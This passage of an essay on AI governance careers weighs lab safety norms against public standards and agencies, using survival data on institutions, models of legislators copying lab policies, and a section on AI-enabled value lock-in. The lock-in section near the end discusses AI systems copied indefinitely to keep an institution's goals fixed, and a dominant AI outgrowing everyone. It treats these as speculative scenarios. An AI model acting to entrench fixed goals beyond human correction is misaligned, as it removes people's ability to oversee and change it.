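Forecasts don't settle this question. In 2025 MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, but he admitted that superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, did not share many of his views. Human-level AI also might not end the decisive period, since people could still have important choices to make for years after it arrives.

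She doesn't have to pick one value of T, though. If she thinks T is either three or fifteen years, the lab norm comes out ahead only if she puts more than a 75% chance on three, because the standard's advantage at fifteen years is much larger than its disadvantage at three.

However, these inputs are probably too pessimistic about the lab. The pledges that Google and Anthropic withdrew lasted roughly nine years in total, so the rate of loss is about 0.22 a year, or lower if we count pledges that survive. At 0.22, the lab norm lasts 2.2 years in the short case and 4.4 in the long one, and the standard takes almost ten years to catch up. The lab is then the better choice if she gives the short case more than a 39% chance.

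The inputs also favor the standard. A new standard that took almost 41 months, as EN 18286 did, would miss a three-year period entirely and give 4.9 years over fifteen. With both corrections, the fifteen-year case is close to a tie.

The other factors could easily outweigh differences of this size. A rule that binds four equally large labs governs four times as much development as one lab's policy, which would almost cancel the lab norm's advantage in the first column of the table. She probably also has a better chance of changing the text on a small committee. But the European standards finished so far hardly apply to frontier development, and a standard that governs almost none of it has little influence however long it lasts.

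A decision has much more influence if it binds labs soon. The AI Office is now deciding how to enforce rules that already apply to most of the leading labs. Suppose one of those decisions takes six months to bind and is as durable as the standard in the table. It would be in force for 2.1 years in the three-year case, which is about as good as the more durable lab norm, and for 7.3 years in the fifteen-year case, which is much better. So she should probably ask how soon a body's next decision will bind a lab before asking what kind of body it is.

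### How long do public bodies last?

In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) traced 426 American government agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had ended by 1997. That is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, although Lewis's text gives 62%. His main analysis covers 6,477 agency-years, so about 3.9% of agencies ended each year, less than half the rate of loss assumed for the standard.

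Agencies and their norms don't always end together, however. Lewis counted an agency as dead if the government abolished it outright or changed its name, location and function together. In most cases another agency took over the work. When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission, for example, it set up a new board in the Department of Transportation for the remaining tasks. An agency can also lose a norm while it still exists, as happened when the White House stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. The 3.9% is therefore a rough guide to h, which could be higher or lower.

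Politics explains much of the risk. The rate of termination was about 67% higher when the president came from a different party than the one in office when the agency was created. It also roughly doubled when one party held both the presidency and Congress, and agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. CAISI has had all three disadvantages. Multiplying Lewis's estimates together implies that its risk is nearly seven times that of a statutory agency under divided government and a president from the party that held office at its creation. CAISI is smaller than most agencies in his sample, so the exact figure means little, but its risk does seem higher. Divided government from January should remove one of these disadvantages, and the bill to put CAISI into law would remove another.

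#### Are the youngest bodies the most fragile?

In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) found in Lewis's data that an agency's risk of ending starts low, peaks at around year five and then declines. They estimated that an agency's odds of ending in its fifth year were about twice its odds in its first, and about twice those of an agency more than twenty years old. They were testing political scientists' long-held assumption that the risk is highest just after an agency's creation and falls every year as it gathers allies.

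Carpenter and Lewis explain the pattern by how politicians learn. Closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse, and politicians mostly learn about its quality from rare, conspicuous failures, so they wait until they are confident that it is bad. The pattern held when Carpenter and Lewis controlled for changes of party, which counts against the obvious alternative that an agency's first few years are safe because its creators are still in power. The timing of the peak is uncertain, since year two was statistically indistinguishable from year five and the peak came later in some of their models.

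The AI Office, the British institute and CAISI are all about three years old. If they follow this pattern, they are entering the years when their survival is most at risk, and a conspicuous failure, such as a model that passes their tests and then does serious harm, would hurt them more now than in 2040. Someone who joins one of them might reasonably spend part of her time helping it survive, even if she joined to write rules.

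International organisations seem to have a similar early grace period. Governments founded 561 intergovernmental organisations between 1815 and 2005, and 218 of them had ceased to exist by 2015. Only 47, or about 8% of those founded, died in their first ten years, and about 64 died in their second ten. Deaths rose sharply around the two world wars and again after the Cold War. Organisations with global membership lasted much longer than regional ones, and technical organisations lasted longer than security ones. *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies only 21 deaths among major organisations since 1815, a much lower rate than among minor ones.

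WAICO is the only one of the four new international AI bodies that is clearly an intergovernmental organisation in its own right. The figures are encouraging for WAICO if it becomes a broad technical organisation, but less so if its members come to treat it as one side's bloc.

#### Surviving without working

An organisation can also keep its offices open and achieve almost nothing. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined 70 international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. She classed about 52% as alive, 38% as "zombies" and 10% as dead. The zombies were still somewhat active, but their members traded less with each other than their size, distance apart and other basic features would predict.

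The measure is rather harsh. ECOWAS, a West African group, did little for trade but became good at peacekeeping instead. An organisation could also count as a zombie despite improving trade, if trade between its members started far below the prediction. Even so, if we take Gray's percentages at face value, fewer than six in ten of the surviving organisations were working. Applying that share to the standard in the table would cut its 5.6 years to 3.2, still more than the lab norm's 2.0 but less than the more durable lab norm's 4.4.

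Gray found that organisations were more likely to be alive if they could attract good staff and if their secretariats had some freedom to make policy. The Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM put its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, partly to honour the country's prime minister. Guyana was then fairly prosperous for the region. It later became poor and its capital violent, which the founders could hardly have foreseen, and the secretariat struggled to fill senior posts. Good people might also go where an organisation is already doing well, so the link with staffing doesn't prove that better staff would rescue a bad one. But a capable person who joins WAICO's Secretariat or the UN panel's small staff may well do more for it than a better clause in its founding text would.

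### When opponents help to design the body

The political scientist Terry Moe argued in his 1989 chapter *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* that many agencies are unable to do their jobs from the start because some of the people who design them want them to fail. Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of student notes on the chapter, quotes his view that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective." In return for letting an agency exist, its opponents can often demand chances to appeal and delay, and arrangements that let politicians interfere.

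Supporters also damage an agency because they expect to lose power one day, so they bind it with detailed rules that their successors can't easily bend. They would prefer a more flexible agency if they could be sure of staying in charge. One of Moe's examples is OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator. Trade unions burdened it with awkward mechanisms to force it to act, and businesses secured a fragmented structure.

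Moe also thought that the first choices about an agency's structure normally last longest and matter most. This supports trying to influence bodies while they are young, but also means that a crippling clause may last as long as a good one. The RAISE Act's reduced fines are a likely example, though not every limit on a new body is meant to sabotage it.

The woman with ten years to give might therefore achieve more by keeping one bad clause out of a founding text than by adding an ambitious one. If a bill let a regulator demand a lab's documents only after proving that a model had caused harm, the regulator could rarely act in time, however large its fines. Clauses like this attract less attention than fines, so one well-informed objector has a better chance of stopping them.

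Gray doubts that Moe's argument fits international bodies as well. She points out that governments don't have to create these bodies, and would hardly rent a building and hire staff for one they expected to fail. Her point is persuasive for WAICO, which will need its own headquarters and staff, but weaker for the UN bodies, which run largely on existing staff and let governments appear active at little expense.

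An agency's design can also make it last longer. Lewis (2004) found in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* that agencies insulated from the president lasted longer than others. The insulation might be a fixed term for the agency's head, a limit on how many of its commissioners come from one party, or an exemption from White House budget review. Lewis argues that such agencies stay closer to what Congress wants, and it is usually Congress that would have to abolish them.

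He regards this as a problem because it leaves presidents with a government they can't manage. Reformers face a similar problem. A fixed term for CAISI's director would have made it harder for the White House to remove Collin Burns, but it would also protect a director who ignored evidence of danger. Insulation makes an institution's norms harder to change, so the best time to influence a body is just before it gets such protection.

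### Would the norm have come about anyway?

All of this assumes that her effort makes a difference. Competition might push every lab towards the same norms no matter who works there. Google and Anthropic both cited rivals when they loosened their promises, and different employees might not have prevented either decision.

But labs with the same rivals have made different choices. Anthropic, for example, refused military terms that Google and OpenAI accepted. Competition seems to leave a lab some freedom, though less for norms that cost it revenue. Someone who wants labs to delay dangerous models therefore has a stronger reason to work on rules that bind all labs.

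Influence over public bodies also has a contingency problem, because many people tend to have the same good idea at once. Plant makes this point about MacAskill's historical cases. Campaigners for women's rights, gay rights and animal rights seem to have had similar ideas at around the same time, so he suspects that removing any one of them would have changed the timing by decades at most. Similarly, all four speakers at the Security Council asked for AI incidents to be reported. A fifth advocate would hardly affect whether governments adopt reporting, though she might affect what counts as an incident.

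If the norm would have come into force without her after k years, her effort counts only until then, so k replaces T in the calculation whenever k is smaller. With k at five, the figure for the standard in the fifteen-year case falls from 5.6 years to 1.7, while the figure for the original lab norm falls only from 2.0 to 1.8. The standard's advantage came from its later years, when other people were most likely to have established it anyway.

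In the three-year case, k makes no difference because five years is already too late. Plant's doubts therefore matter much less to someone who expects the decisive choices to be made soon.

### When a lab's practice becomes a rule

Influence at a lab can also act through public bodies, although the comparison so far has treated the two kinds of influence as alternatives. The Code of Practice and SB 53 drew on the labs' safety frameworks, so an employee who improved one of those frameworks in 2024 may have affected companies she never worked for.

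Suppose legislators have a one-in-ten chance of copying a lab norm into a rule for four equally large labs, and the rule has the same delay and durability as the standard in the table. We can measure the result in lab-years, where one lab-year is one lab following the norm for a year.

| Source of the effect | T = 3 | T = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's own practice | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| The chance of a copied rule | 0.2 | 2.2 |
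| Total | 1.7 | 4.2 |

(The first column doesn't quite add up because of rounding.) Over fifteen years, more than half the value of changing the lab comes from the chance that legislators copy it, compared with very little over three years.

A rule copied from a lab's policy can also outlast the lab's own version. The Code still requires Anthropic to hold back models with unacceptable risks, for example, although the company has dropped its own promise to pause alone.

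The one-in-ten chance should cover only cases in which legislators wouldn't have found a similar rule elsewhere. They can copy ideas from academics, other industries or a rival lab, so the true figure might be much lower. They can also copy bad practice, so an employee who accepts a weak version of a policy to get it adopted quickly may be setting the terms of a law.

This makes a mixed career more attractive. She could spend two or three years on a lab's testing team, learn to tell which evidence reveals a problem, and then take that knowledge to the AI Office or a committee in Congress. The plan works less well if the decisive period is short, because she might move after the important choices have been made. Her time at the lab would also make capture more likely if she kept her shares or hoped to go back.

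### Could AI make existing institutions permanent?

So far, T has marked the end of the period in which norms matter. A stronger claim is that advanced AI could make whatever institutions exist at that point permanent.

Values usually fade partly because the people who hold them die. In passages quoted in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill argues that an AI system could avoid this, since people or the system itself could copy its software exactly and move it to new machines indefinitely. Those in power could build AI agents that share their goals, write the goals into the agents directly, or perhaps one day upload their own minds. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe how an institution could preserve its goals by keeping a detailed digital record of them, storing many copies so that errors in one can be found by checking the others, and having AI systems carry out the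 goals. They argue that it would be technically possible for such an institution to last for millions of years if it faced no serious opposition, but they don't claim that people will choose to create one.

If they are right, the most important factor is whether a norm is in force when the freeze happens. The chance of that is e^(−hT) for any norm that takes effect before T.

| Norm | Chance of being in force at T = 3 | Chance of being in force at T = 15 |
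|---|---|---|
| Lab norm (h = 0.5) | 22% | Less than 0.1% |
| Standard (h = 0.1) | 74% | 22% |

Durability now matters far more than an early start, and the standard comes out ahead in both columns. It would still be useless if it came after the freeze, as a standard that took 41 months would in the first column. A person could do better at a lab by acting later, since a lab norm she secures six months before the freeze has a 78% chance of lasting until then. In theory, she should work on durable public bodies first and move to a lab shortly before the freeze, but she can't know when the freeze is near.

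The norm's content matters even more than usual here, because the arrangements most likely to become permanent are the goals that companies train into their models and the rules about who may instruct those models. Labs decide both directly, in documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec, and the people who control a lab's charter can overrule its staff. A European standard on record-keeping could survive until T without affecting either.

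Hanson objects in his post that living forever doesn't give anyone control of the world, because we can easily imagine many immortal beings competing with each other. It doesn't keep values fixed either, since even software that lasts indefinitely keeps being changed and tends to decay. He concludes that MacAskill's argument requires one power to take over and impose its values everywhere. The only route to this that Hanson finds remotely adequate is an AI that very quickly outgrows everyone else, which he doubts will happen.

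These are good reasons to think permanent lock-in is unlikely without a dominant power. They don't rule it out, because Finnveden and his co-authors also assume an institution strong enough to resist its rivals, and it would have a motive to stop its software from drifting. The disagreement is mostly about whether such an institution will exist.

A small chance of something permanent can also dominate the calculation. If she gives lock-in a 1% chance and expects it to last a million years, the expected duration is 10,000 years, which makes every other number here negligible. She should be wary of this result, because the 1% is a guess and she would also need to know whether the clause she wrote in 2027 would still be doing good in a world that nobody can picture.

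Rapid progress could also make norms obsolete instead of permanent. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill asks listeners to imagine a century of technological change in ten years, with institutions still working at their present speed. At that pace, the 41 months EN 18286 took would contain about 34 years of change. He expects companies to hand work to AI faster than governments, which have to worry about privacy, procurement and legitimacy. If he is right, a standard could remain legally in force long after it stopped describing anything labs do, and the low rate of loss assumed for it would be misleading. A young body would then need enough technical staff and freedom to rewrite its rules in weeks.
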